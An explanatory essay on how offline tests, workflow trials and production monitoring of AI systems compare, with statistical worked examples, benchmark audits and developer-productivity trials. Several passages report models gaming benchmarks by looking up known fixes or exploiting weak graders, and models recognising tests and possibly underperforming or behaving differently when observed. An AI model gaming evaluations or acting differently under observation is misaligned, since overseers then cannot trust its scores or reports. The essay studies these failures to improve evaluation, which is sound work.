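# Offline tests, workflow trials and production monitoring of AI systems: what each shows and how to combine them

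## Three ways to test an AI system

AI evaluation is the systematic assessment of what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how it affects people. Companies evaluate a system before release to decide whether to release it, and afterwards to decide whether to keep, change or withdraw it. Buyers, regulators and outside researchers also run evaluations. In the industry, "evals" usually means only automated tests with a fixed set of questions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for experiments with human participants, objects to this usage because it leaves out studies of people.

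Most of the evidence about an AI system comes from three methods. An offline test is a repeatable test of an AI system on a fixed set of inputs, with a fixed scoring method and no live users. A workflow trial is a planned, observed study in which people do real or realistic work with the AI system, usually in comparison with people working without it. Production monitoring uses logs, samples, feedback and incident reports to measure how a released system behaves and the effects of its use.

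Suppose an online shop wants help with refunds. It buys access to a language model, an AI that reads and writes text, and builds an assistant around it. When a customer writes in, the assistant looks up the order, checks the returns policy, drafts a reply and proposes an action, such as a $60 refund. A human employee then approves, edits or rejects the draft. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists incorrect information, policy violations, unfinished transactions and misunderstood intentions as possible failures in customer service. The shop wants to know how often such failures will happen and whether the assistant is worth having.

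### The offline test

The shop's engineers write 200 test cases. Each one contains a customer's request, a copy of the order database, the returns policy and a description of the right result. The AI company Anthropic outlines such a case in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools. The assistant must verify a frustrated customer's identity, issue a refund of no more than $100, send a confirmation and finish within ten turns of conversation. A separate AI model reads the exchange and judges whether the assistant showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

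A grader decides whether an output is correct, good or harmful, and it can be a program, an AI model or a person. Programs are fast and consistent, but they reject good answers in an unexpected form. AI models are better at grading open-ended replies, but someone has to check their grades against human judgement. Human experts are the standard for checking the other two, but they are slow and expensive.

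A good grader checks what happened as well as what the assistant wrote, because an assistant can announce a refund that isn't in the database. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark (a shared offline test on which many groups compare systems), checks both. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. An AI model plays the customer, so an offline test can include a whole conversation, though not one with a real customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that a task counts as a success only if the database ends in exactly the expected state and the replies contain all the required information, which a program checks by matching text.

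Language models' output also varies from one run to the next, so engineers run each case several times. In an example from Anthropic, an assistant that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row about 42% of the time (0.75³). The 42% figure matters more for a shop whose customers all expect the right answer.

Engineers who send questions straight to the language model learn about the model, but to learn about the product built on it, they need to run the whole assistant, with its database access and policy text. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes an older example, the PeopleLens, smart glasses that help blind children locate and identify the people around them. The developers combined a state-of-the-art model for locating people with a face-recognition algorithm that had previously scored above 90%. The combined system recognised only 10% of people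 in a realistic set of images, where people did not always face the camera. The drop can't be attributed to the combination or the images alone, because both changed at once, but the developers could not have predicted it from the component scores.

Even a test of the complete assistant leaves out the employee, because every proposed refund goes straight into the copied database. In the shop, an attentive employee would stop some of the bad refunds, though a tired one might let them all through.

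### The workflow trial

To find out which, the shop recruits 120 employees for four weeks. Sixty handle refunds with the assistant and sixty without it. The shop is now studying people working with the product. Before starting, it picks the result it cares about most, which is the share of cases that employees close correctly with no second complaint within a week.

Random assignment means that chance decides who gets the assistant. If employees chose for themselves, the keenest and most skilled might volunteer first, and their good results would look like an effect of the assistant. The sixty employees without the assistant are the comparison group. They work through the same weeks under the same policy, so their results give an estimate of what would have happened without it. Results might have changed anyway, because employees get better with practice and January may be quiet. *Principles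 and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls random assignment the only credible way to estimate the causal effect of making AI available, but it accepts other designs, with their assumptions spelled out, where randomising is not feasible.

Suppose employees with the assistant close 78% of cases correctly and those without it close 74%. The difference is four percentage points, but a different sample of employees and cases would have given a slightly different number. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the estimate. If the shop repeated the trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true difference. If the shop's interval runs from 1 to 7 points, the assistant probably helps, though perhaps only a little. If it runs from −3 to 11, the shop cannot rule out that the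 assistant makes things worse. The calculation also has to account for the similarity between cases handled by the same employee, because a thousand cases from ten people give much less information than a thousand cases from a thousand people.

Offline scores need intervals as well. If the assistant passes 170 of the 200 test cases, its score is 85%, with a 95% interval of roughly 80% to 90%. With 50 cases and the same score, the interval widens to about 75% to 95%, which is enough to hide most differences between rival products. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has used 22 language models and three popular benchmarks to show how evaluators can estimate this uncertainty more efficiently. These intervals don't account for errors caused by a faulty grader or by test cases that are nothing like the requests of the shop's real customers.

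Trials can go wrong too. Employees in the comparison group may use a public chatbot on their phones. The supplier may update the model halfway through. Some employees who are given the assistant will ignore it, and the usual practice is to count them anyway, comparing everyone who was offered the assistant with everyone who was not. This measures the effect of offering the assistant, which is what the shop is deciding whether to do.

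Some workflow trials are not randomised. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports a NIST pilot with three levels of testing. In one of these, field testing, people used AI applications in realistic settings. Observing such use can expose confusion and misplaced trust, but with no comparison group it cannot provide an estimate of how the same people would have managed without AI.

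### Production monitoring

The shop now gives the assistant to all its employees, and over the following year the drafts reach 400,000 customers. The shop can now study the service as a whole population uses it. It logs every draft, counts how often employees edit or reject one, tracks refunds it later has to reverse, reads a random sample of conversations each week and collects complaints.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report, define the post-deployment period as beginning once a system is in at least partial working operation. Monitoring, for them, is any type of measurement during that period, continuous or not. They sort it into six categories, which translate easily to the shop:

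- Functionality: do refunds still come out right?
- Operations: does the assistant stay online when orders peak?
- Human factors: do employees understand the drafts they approve?
- Security: have fraudsters found wording that produces refunds?
- Compliance: do the replies respect consumer law?
- Large-scale impacts: is the service good for people overall?

The main advantage of production monitoring is scale. Suppose a serious error has a prevalence of one in 20,000, meaning that one conversation in 20,000 triggers it. A set of 200 representative test cases has about a 1% chance of containing an example, whereas 400,000 production conversations should contain about 20, though someone still has to notice them.

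Mistakes are hard to notice in production because real conversations don't come with correct answers to check against. Anthropic credits production monitoring with providing "ground truth on how agents actually perform" and, in the same table, faults it for lacking ground truth for grading. Both points are fair, because a log records what the assistant did, but someone has to investigate whether the customer was entitled to a refund.

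Logs are also weak evidence about causes. If complaints fall after the release, the cause may be the assistant, or it may be that the shop switched to a better courier that month. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats usage logs as support for claims of correlation only. A company can address this with an A/B test, which randomly gives users one of two versions during ordinary use and compares the results. However, an A/B test makes customers experimental subjects and takes days or weeks to gather enough traffic.

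### How the methods compare

| | Offline test | Workflow trial | Production monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is under test | A model, or a product built on it | A person working with the product | A service used by a whole population |
| Repeatability | High: the same cases run again on every version | Low to moderate: people, tasks and models change | Low: past conditions do not return |
| Realism | Limited by the test cases and any simulated users | Moderate to high, depending on the tasks and setting | Highest: actual users and actual stakes |
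| Cause and effect | Strong for changes to the system, none for effects on people | Strong with random assignment and a comparison group | Weak, unless the company runs an A/B test |
| Cost | High to build, then fairly low per run | High every time | Data cheap to collect, costly to instrument and interpret |
| Speed | Often minutes to hours once built | Often weeks to months | Quick for crashes, slow for subtle or delayed harm |
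| Who bears the harm of a failure | No live user | Participants, and any customers whose real cases they handle | Users and others affected, often before the company knows |

Some of these entries are debatable. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, drew a similar comparison in May 2026 and described randomised trials as only "perhaps" highly realistic. Employees who know they are being watched may work differently, and a two-hour exercise represents a month of work poorly. METR also expects trials to become more expensive, because the extra effort people need to complete tasks without AI keeps growing. It noted selection effects in data from wide deployment, because the people who adopt a tool and the tasks they give it are not a random sample.

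Offline tests can show cause and effect, but only for the test score. If the shop's engineers rewrite one instruction to the assistant, rerun the 200 cases enough times and see the score rise by ten points, the rewrite very likely caused the rise, because everything else stayed the same. The test doesn't show whether any employee or customer ended up better off.

That gap concerns predictive validity, which is how well a test result forecasts the outcome that matters in use. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) frames it as whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. Predictive validity is separate from repeatability, because a test can return the same score on every run and still forecast nothing. To check it, the shop would need offline scores for several versions of its assistant and, later, the rate of wrong refunds under each one. If the versions with higher scores also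 produced fewer wrong refunds, the test would have some predictive validity for that outcome in that shop. A trial result needs the same check before anyone applies it to a new workforce or a new model.

Evaluators seldom combine technical and human-centred evidence. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers in which 83% covered technical performance, 30% included human-centred evaluation and only 15% did both. The two kinds of evidence may also diverge. According to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), models with comparable capability scores can behave differently and lead to different outcomes for their users.

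### Methods in between

Several common practices combine features of the main methods. A replay test has a new model write the next reply in real past conversations, which gives an offline test more realistic inputs. Shadow running gives a system live inputs and records its outputs, but nobody sees or acts on them. Staged exposure gives a new system to progressively larger groups, and the system must pass a check before each expansion.

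### Where the advocates disagree

Hardly anyone argues for using only one method. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), for instance, argues for monitoring deployed systems but says that monitoring should not replace benchmarks. The disagreement is about which evidence to rely on most when money is short or the results conflict.

One position is to rely mainly on offline tests, because they are repeatable and catch failures before any customer encounters them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective but are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. A second is to rely mainly on trials with people, on the ground that most AI systems are meant to change what people can do, and only a comparison with people who lack the system measures that change. A third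 is to give most weight to live use. Its supporters can cite *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), which says that testing before release finds certain classes of failure but cannot fully anticipate how systems behave in complex social and technical settings.

Evidence could settle much of the disagreement between advocates of offline tests and advocates of live use. The case for offline tests depends on whether scores at least roughly predict results in use, and it would be stronger if replayed conversations could substitute for live ones. The case for live use depends on whether warning signs appear before harm has spread far. Data on outcomes such as refunds cannot settle whether a company may experiment on its customers without asking them.

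## The case for repeatable offline tests

AI products change often. The supplier replaces the model, engineers rewrite the instructions, or someone connects a new tool, and any of these changes can break something that worked before. An offline test runs every version on the same cases under the same conditions, so a change in the score has only a few possible causes. Defenders of offline tests think no other method separates good changes from bad ones as cheaply.

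According to Anthropic, engineers without such tests wait for complaints, reproduce the fault by hand, fix it and hope they have broken nothing else. With a test suite, they can run hundreds of cases after every edit. Anthropic also says that when a new model comes out, teams with tests upgrade in days, while teams without them spend weeks checking it. Anthropic sells models and benefits from quick upgrades, but tests would save just as much time for a team that rejected the new model.

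Much of this speed comes from regression tests, which contain tasks the system already handles. The system should pass nearly all of them, so a fall from 99% to 95% suggests that the last edit broke something. A separate set of harder tasks measures progress, and once the system reliably passes those, engineers can move them into the regression suite.

Offline tests also cover situations that nobody should stage with real customers. The shop can send its refund assistant a fraudster's script or a simulated message from a suicidal customer a thousand times without hurting anyone, provided that the test is isolated from live systems. An assistant connected to the payment system can send real refunds during a test, so engineers run it in a sandbox, an environment where its actions affect nothing outside.

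### Building the test

The shop first has to write down the claim that the score should support. "The assistant is good at refunds" is too vague. "Given a customer's message, the order record and the returns policy, the assistant proposes the refund that the policy allows" is specific enough to test, and it clearly leaves out tone and speed. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and to state what they exclude.

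Test tasks sampled at random from last quarter's requests show how well the system handles ordinary requests. Cases from the complaints queue make a good regression suite, but the score on them doesn't estimate how often customers meet a failure. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 real failures, because early changes to a product have effects large enough to see in a small set. Two experts should independently reach the same verdict on each task, and a known correct solution should pass, which shows that the task is possible. The set also needs requests that the assistant should refuse, because engineers who test only on cases that deserve a refund can end up with an assistant that refunds everyone.

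Engineers who adjust the assistant until it passes a set of tasks can no longer trust its score on that set. The International Network calls tuning and testing on the same tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends three separate sets: a handful of tasks for exploration, a larger set for tuning, and a final set that nobody looks at until tuning is over.

The test environment also needs to stay the same between runs, including the computer's memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one model on the same programming tasks under six different limits on computing resources. The model scored six percentage points higher under the loosest limit than under the strictest. Extra resources mostly prevented crashes, up to about three times the recommended amount. Beyond that, they let the model use more demanding methods and solve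 tasks it had previously failed. Anthropic therefore advises scepticism about leads of under three percentage points unless the setups match. For the shop, this means recording the model version, settings, tools and time limits, and starting each run from a clean copy of the database.

The scoring rule should usually reward the right result by any acceptable route, since an assistant may find a valid one that the test's writers didn't consider. Small faults in a rule can change scores substantially. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader expected "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". After a researcher fixed this and other faults and made the software around the model less restrictive, it scored 95%. In comments on NIST's draft guidance, Princeton University researchers said that accuracy alone is not enough and that evaluators should also measure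 reliability.

If an AI model does the grading, people have to grade a representative sample of the same outputs. Suppose they find that the AI grader catches 80% of bad drafts and wrongly flags 3% of good ones. If 4% of drafts are bad, the grader will flag 0.80 × 0.04 + 0.03 × 0.96, or about 6.1% of them all. The shop can recover the true rate by calculating (0.061 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), which is about 4%. The 80% and 3% are also estimates, and their errors widen the interval around the corrected rate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a method by Feng and colleagues for calibrating an imperfect AI grader when the aim is to certify a failure rate below a set limit.

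The shop then runs each test several times, because scores vary between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports on 60,000 attempts by AI agents at one set of programming tasks. Scores based on a single run per task differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. Some variation remained even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's output least random.

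Repetition has limits, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out. With n tasks and K runs of each:

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + variance between runs / K) / n

In Miller's example, where tasks range evenly from impossible to certain, running each task twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. More runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks.

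### Is 83% better than 80%?

Suppose the shop's final set has 500 tasks, and each version of the assistant attempts each task once. The current version passes 400 tasks (80%) and a new version passes 415 (83%).

The simplest analysis treats the two scores as if they came from separate samples. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of tasks passed. That gives 1.79 points for the current version and 1.68 for the new one. The standard error of the difference is

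SE(difference) = √(1.79² + 1.68²) = 2.45 points

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 4.8 points. The new version could be anywhere from 1.8 points worse to 7.8 points better.

But both versions attempted the same tasks, and the shop can compare them task by task:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Current version passes | 375 | 25 |
| Current version fails | 40 | 60 |

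On 435 tasks the versions did equally well. Those tasks include the very easy and the very hard ones, which add noise to each separate score but none to the difference between them. If the new version wins w tasks and loses l, then

SE(paired) = √(w + l − (w − l)² / n) / n = √(40 + 25 − 15² / 500) / 500 = 0.01607

or 1.607 points, for a margin of about 3.1. (Miller's formula has n − 1 in one place where this one has n, which hardly matters with 500 tasks.) The interval now runs from −0.1 to 6.1 points.

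Pairing has cut the margin of error by about a third without adding test cases, but the result still falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. If the versions were equally good and each of the 65 disagreements were a coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as 40 to 25, in either direction, would turn up about 8% of the time.

The shop would need about 1,130 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of three points, given this much disagreement between versions. Miller gets 969 from a slightly different example and suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new test.

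These formulas assume the tasks are independent. If the shop wrote 50 requests and reworded each one ten ways, it has closer to 50 independent tasks than 500. Miller found that allowing for groups of related tasks made the standard error on one reading test three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

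The intervals also describe performance on the broader population of similar requests. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces its guidance on statistical models, distinguishes this from accuracy on the fixed questions alone. Accuracy on the fixed questions is less uncertain because it excludes the variation that comes from choosing different questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed set while the evidence about the broader population remains inconclusive. The shop needs the wider interval because it wants to know how the model will perform for future customers.

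The last step is to set a release threshold, which the shop should do before anyone sees the scores. The shop might decide to release the new version if the whole interval lies above −1, meaning it is at most one point worse. The paired result passes this threshold and the unpaired one fails, so the shop must also choose the analysis in advance. It should also limit how many versions it tries. Twenty comparisons between equally good versions, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will produce one false alarm on average. Tools such as *evalci* (2026) correct for this.

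Severe failures need a separate threshold. If the assistant never sends a refund to the wrong person in 500 representative tasks, the true rate of wrong refunds could still be as high as 0.6% (one-sided 95% limit). At that rate, the shop would send about 2,400 wrong refunds while serving 400,000 customers in its first year. To rule out rare harms, the shop would need a much larger test or one that concentrates on situations where those harms are likely.

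### Missing situations and leaked answers

A test contains only what somebody thought to include. Defenders of offline tests reply that teams can add every failure a customer reports as a permanent case. This works well for preventing repeats, but a customer has to encounter each new failure first. New cases also help when a test becomes too easy. Qodo, which makes code-review software, was initially unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests missed the model's gains on longer tasks. It then built a new test.

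Automation can also cause omissions that are harder to notice. The International Network warns that evaluators can gradually come to favour whatever a machine can score easily. The shop's program can quickly check a refund amount, so the test may focus on those amounts and neglect whether the reply would make sense to a worried customer. The usual remedy is to have people review the transcripts periodically.

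Leaked answers are harder to spot because they raise the score. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects, whose code and fixes are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which one model questioned three others about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks, which means those tasks were in their training data.

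Models can also find answers during the test. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding assistant. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark. It judged that the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the web, in 63% of the successful attempts. When Cursor blocked web access and removed the projects' later history, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The drop is much smaller than the share of fixes the model looked up, so the model could apparently have solved most of those tasks unaided. Cursor's own model fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

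Sealing the test environment is a good way to address leaks during the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, for instance, describes a setup with no network access and no project history from after the original problem report. The remedy for leaks through training is sequestered data, meaning test data that developers never receive.

NIST launched a programme of this kind, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, in July 2026. Outside organisations contribute unpublished data and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), the programme began with results from a single model and aims eventually to offer hundreds of tests. It is too small to guide most buyers yet. Because the tasks are secret, outsiders also can't find mistakes in them.

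### Faulty tasks and graders

Those mistakes can be numerous. In the same study of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The audit deliberately picked troublesome tasks, so this is not the fault rate for all 500, but the roughly 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark. In one of them, the hidden tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned.

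OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later audited that benchmark too. By then, leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. AI agents carried out one review, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks. Experienced engineers carried out the other, with five assigned to each task, and found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported.

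Some faults made the test too hard because graders rejected correct work or instructions pointed to the wrong behaviour. Others made it too easy. The engineers judged that weak checking, which lets incomplete fixes pass, was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. A benchmark with both kinds of fault can produce a plausible total while scoring many individual answers incorrectly.

Repairs have not removed the problem. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that wrong solutions could still pass 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. One of these solutions was just a table of the 16 queries that the tests used. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers told three leading models to look for shortcuts in 1,860 tasks from five other benchmarks, and the models found them in 22% of the tasks. Models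 without that instruction would probably cheat less often, so the figure measures how vulnerable the graders are to cheating.

Defenders of offline tests can fairly reply that people found these faults because the tests are fixed. Anyone with access can rerun a task, inspect the grader and publish a correction, which is impossible with last month's live traffic. AI models also make inspection less work, and the auditors of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro produced working corrections for all 23 tasks. This is a good argument for testing as a continuing practice, but a much weaker one for trusting a particular score that a buyer relied on before the audit.

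### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. The model might behave better because it expects to be checked, behave worse because it concludes that a simulated action will hurt nobody, or underperform on purpose. In each case, its test score would not reliably show how it behaves in use.

Models' ability to tell tests from real use is now well documented. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which was which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors.

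These figures probably overstate how often models notice tests unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may differ from any company's own traffic. Li and colleagues review more worrying evidence from several experiments, in which models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal activity linked to recognising a test. Reading a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested is only a partial check, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

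Defenders of offline tests propose measuring how recognisable each test is, reporting that figure beside the score, and making the tests more realistic. Replay tests go furthest towards realism because they start from real conversations. Realism has helped only partly so far. On GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from real occupations, GPT-5.4 tended to respond to the work itself, while two rival models more often treated signs of a test as decisive. Test recognition matters most when testing honesty or safety, because a model that behaves well only under observation would get a good score. It matters less for the shop's refund calculations, unless a model that recognises the test goes looking for the answer. Jain describes a similar case, in which an agent worked out that someone had already fixed its assigned bug and went looking for the fix.

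### What no fixed test can show

Even with better tasks and stricter graders, an offline test leaves out the people who use the system. The shop can add a simulated employee, but that employee will approve or reject drafts as its designers expect. A real employee may read the first fifty drafts carefully, find them all correct and stop reading. Another may distrust the assistant and redo every calculation, so a more accurate version saves no time.

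The test also cannot show what happens to an output after the grader marks it. An employee may copy a correct explanation into the wrong customer's file, or a customer may take a polite refusal as final and give up a legally guaranteed refund. Software maintainers sometimes reject code that passed every test, for reasons the tests did not cover.

Some effects also take time to appear. Over a year, employees may forget the returns policy because they no longer look it up, and customers may discover and share the wording that gets a refund approved. Every offline run starts from the same copied database, which makes two versions of the assistant comparable but prevents the test from showing how a year of use affects employees and customers.

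## The case for observed trials with real people

Advocates of workflow trials argue that a test should include the employee as well as the assistant, because together they determine whether a customer gets the right refund.

A little arithmetic supports them. Suppose the assistant drafts the right refund in 85% of cases. Employees keep 98% of the right drafts and repair 60% of the wrong ones, so

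share of cases closed correctly = 0.85 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 92.3%

Then the supplier releases a model that gets 92% of drafts right. Employees notice the improvement and check less. They now keep 99% of the right drafts but repair only 10% of the wrong ones:

0.92 × 0.99 + 0.08 × 0.10 = 91.9%

The offline score has risen by seven points, but customers are slightly worse off. The 60% and 10% figures describe employees, and figures like these can change whenever the assistant changes.

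Real trials have found such gaps. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices attempt laboratory procedures, some with language models and others with only the internet. The models did well on benchmarks but did not substantially increase the number of novices who completed complex procedures. The best estimate for a typical task was a 1.4-fold increase in success, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so a moderate benefit is likely but a loss is possible. One of the people who helped run the trial says the result surprised most of the experts and skilled forecasters (METR, 2026). An Oxford study of medical advice found a similar gap among members of the public.

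### Designing the trial

The shop first chooses the workflow, which should run from the customer's message to the closed case. A trial of drafting alone would miss the time employees spend checking. The employees should resemble the people who will eventually use the assistant, though budgets often prevent this. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such trials. One had recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Another expected complete novices to gain little from AI at first and perhaps much more after six months of learning. The shop can train everyone before the trial, record their experience with AI, and randomise experienced and inexperienced employees separately so that both arms of the trial have a similar mix.

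The comparison group needs just as much thought, because employees without the assistant still have reply templates, a search engine and colleagues. Paskov and colleagues found that some trials limited the comparison group to basic internet search, while others gave it human experts or different software. An assistant will usually look better against a search engine than against an expert. The shop should give its comparison group whatever employees would use if it didn't buy the assistant.

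Keeping that group away from AI is hard. One interviewee noted that patients in a drug trial probably can't get the drug on their own, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. The researchers suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to using AI without penalty. Dropping everyone who admits to it could make the groups unequal again, so the shop should report its results with and without them.

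Next comes the unit of randomisation, meaning what chance assigns to one group or the other.

| Unit | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Every employee works both ways, so differences in skill largely cancel | Employees may copy the assistant's phrases and shortcuts into cases without it |
| Employee | Nobody switches back and forth | Colleagues share tips, and the trial needs more people |
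| Team | Tips mostly stay within one group | The shop has few teams, so chance differences between them matter more |

The main outcome should be a measure that the assistant can't raise without helping. Several studies of programmers counted lines of code or submitted changes and found increases of 14% to 51%, but AI can write longer code that does the same job. The shop's measure, cases closed correctly with no second complaint within a week, is harder to inflate.

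Measuring other outcomes can reveal problems elsewhere in the work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, rather than running a randomised trial. Coding productivity rose, but software output did not rise to match, partly because AI agents created a bottleneck in code review. The shop should therefore record supervisors' time as well as employees'. It could also test employees without the assistant afterwards. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, ran a trial with 573 consultants who attempted data science tasks outside their skills. Those with ChatGPT scored higher, but the researchers found no evidence that they answered technical questions any better once they no longer had it.

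To see how employees reach these outcomes, the shop can combine software logs with screen recordings and interviews. Employees will know whether they have the assistant, and their expectations may affect their work. The shop can hide this information from the raters who score the finished cases by removing names, dates and any trace of the software. The style of a reply may still reveal who or what drafted it, so the shop can ask raters to guess which group each case came from. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

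The assistant should also stay the same throughout the trial. One of the interviewed researchers noticed that a model had started refusing more requests while the team was still planning its experiment. If every employee in the assistant group gets an update on the same day, the comparison is still fair, but the result covers both the old and new versions. If some get it weeks earlier, employees in the same group will be using different versions at the same time.

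### Why 9,000 patients can count as 4,800

Randomising people rather than individual cases makes a trial's results less precise. Suppose 100 clinicians see 90 patients each, and chance decides which clinicians get an AI assistant. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, just as cases handled by the same employee do.

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this likeness. It is the share of all variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinicians. If one patient's outcome has variance σ², the average over m patients of one clinician has variance

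(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With independent patients it would be σ²/m. The extra factor, called the design effect, arises because each patient's outcome is correlated with those of the other m − 1. Even with a ρ of only 0.01,

design effect = 1 + (90 − 1) × 0.01 = 1.89

effective number of patients = 9,000 / 1.89 ≈ 4,800

The correct confidence interval is about 37% wider than one that ignores which clinician saw each patient. Recruiting more clinicians helps more than having each clinician see more patients. If the same 100 clinicians saw 180 patients each, the effective sample size would rise to about 6,500, but with 200 clinicians seeing 90 patients each, it would rise to about 9,500. Trials in busy clinics, such as one in Kenya, have to plan for this because each clinician sees many patients.

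The formula applies when all of a clinician's patients are in the same group. If the trial randomizes each patient separately, every clinician contributes to both groups, and differences in skill between clinicians largely cancel out. But clinicians may then apply what they learn from the assistant to later patients in the unassisted group.

### Sixteen developers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that randomised individual tasks. The trial tested the tools available from February to June 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced those tools, so the result is now historical.

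Sixteen software developers took part and were paid $150 an hour. Each regularly contributed to a large open-source project, and they had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, that they expected to take two hours at most, and completed 246 of them. For every task, they predicted how long it would take with and without AI. Then, for nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They reported the time they spent on each task, including any changes a reviewer requested, and usually recorded their screens.

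METR measured

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average, but they also happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. After adjusting for difficulty, METR estimated that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

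The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Experts did no better, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI. This is the most worrying finding in the trial for a company that relies on satisfied users to tell it whether a tool saves time, and nobody would have discovered it without random assignment.

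The recordings suggested some reasons. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the developers knew them. They called this analysis speculative because it split an already small sample.

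Sixteen people can't represent programmers in general. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalysed the result, assuming that AI's effect varies between groups as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. It put the probability of an average slowdown at 66% to 79% and found the data compatible with large effects in either direction in other groups. Becker and colleagues themselves warned that AI might speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

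### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero. METR also considers the estimates unreliable, because the developers and tasks most likely to benefit from AI were often missing from the data.

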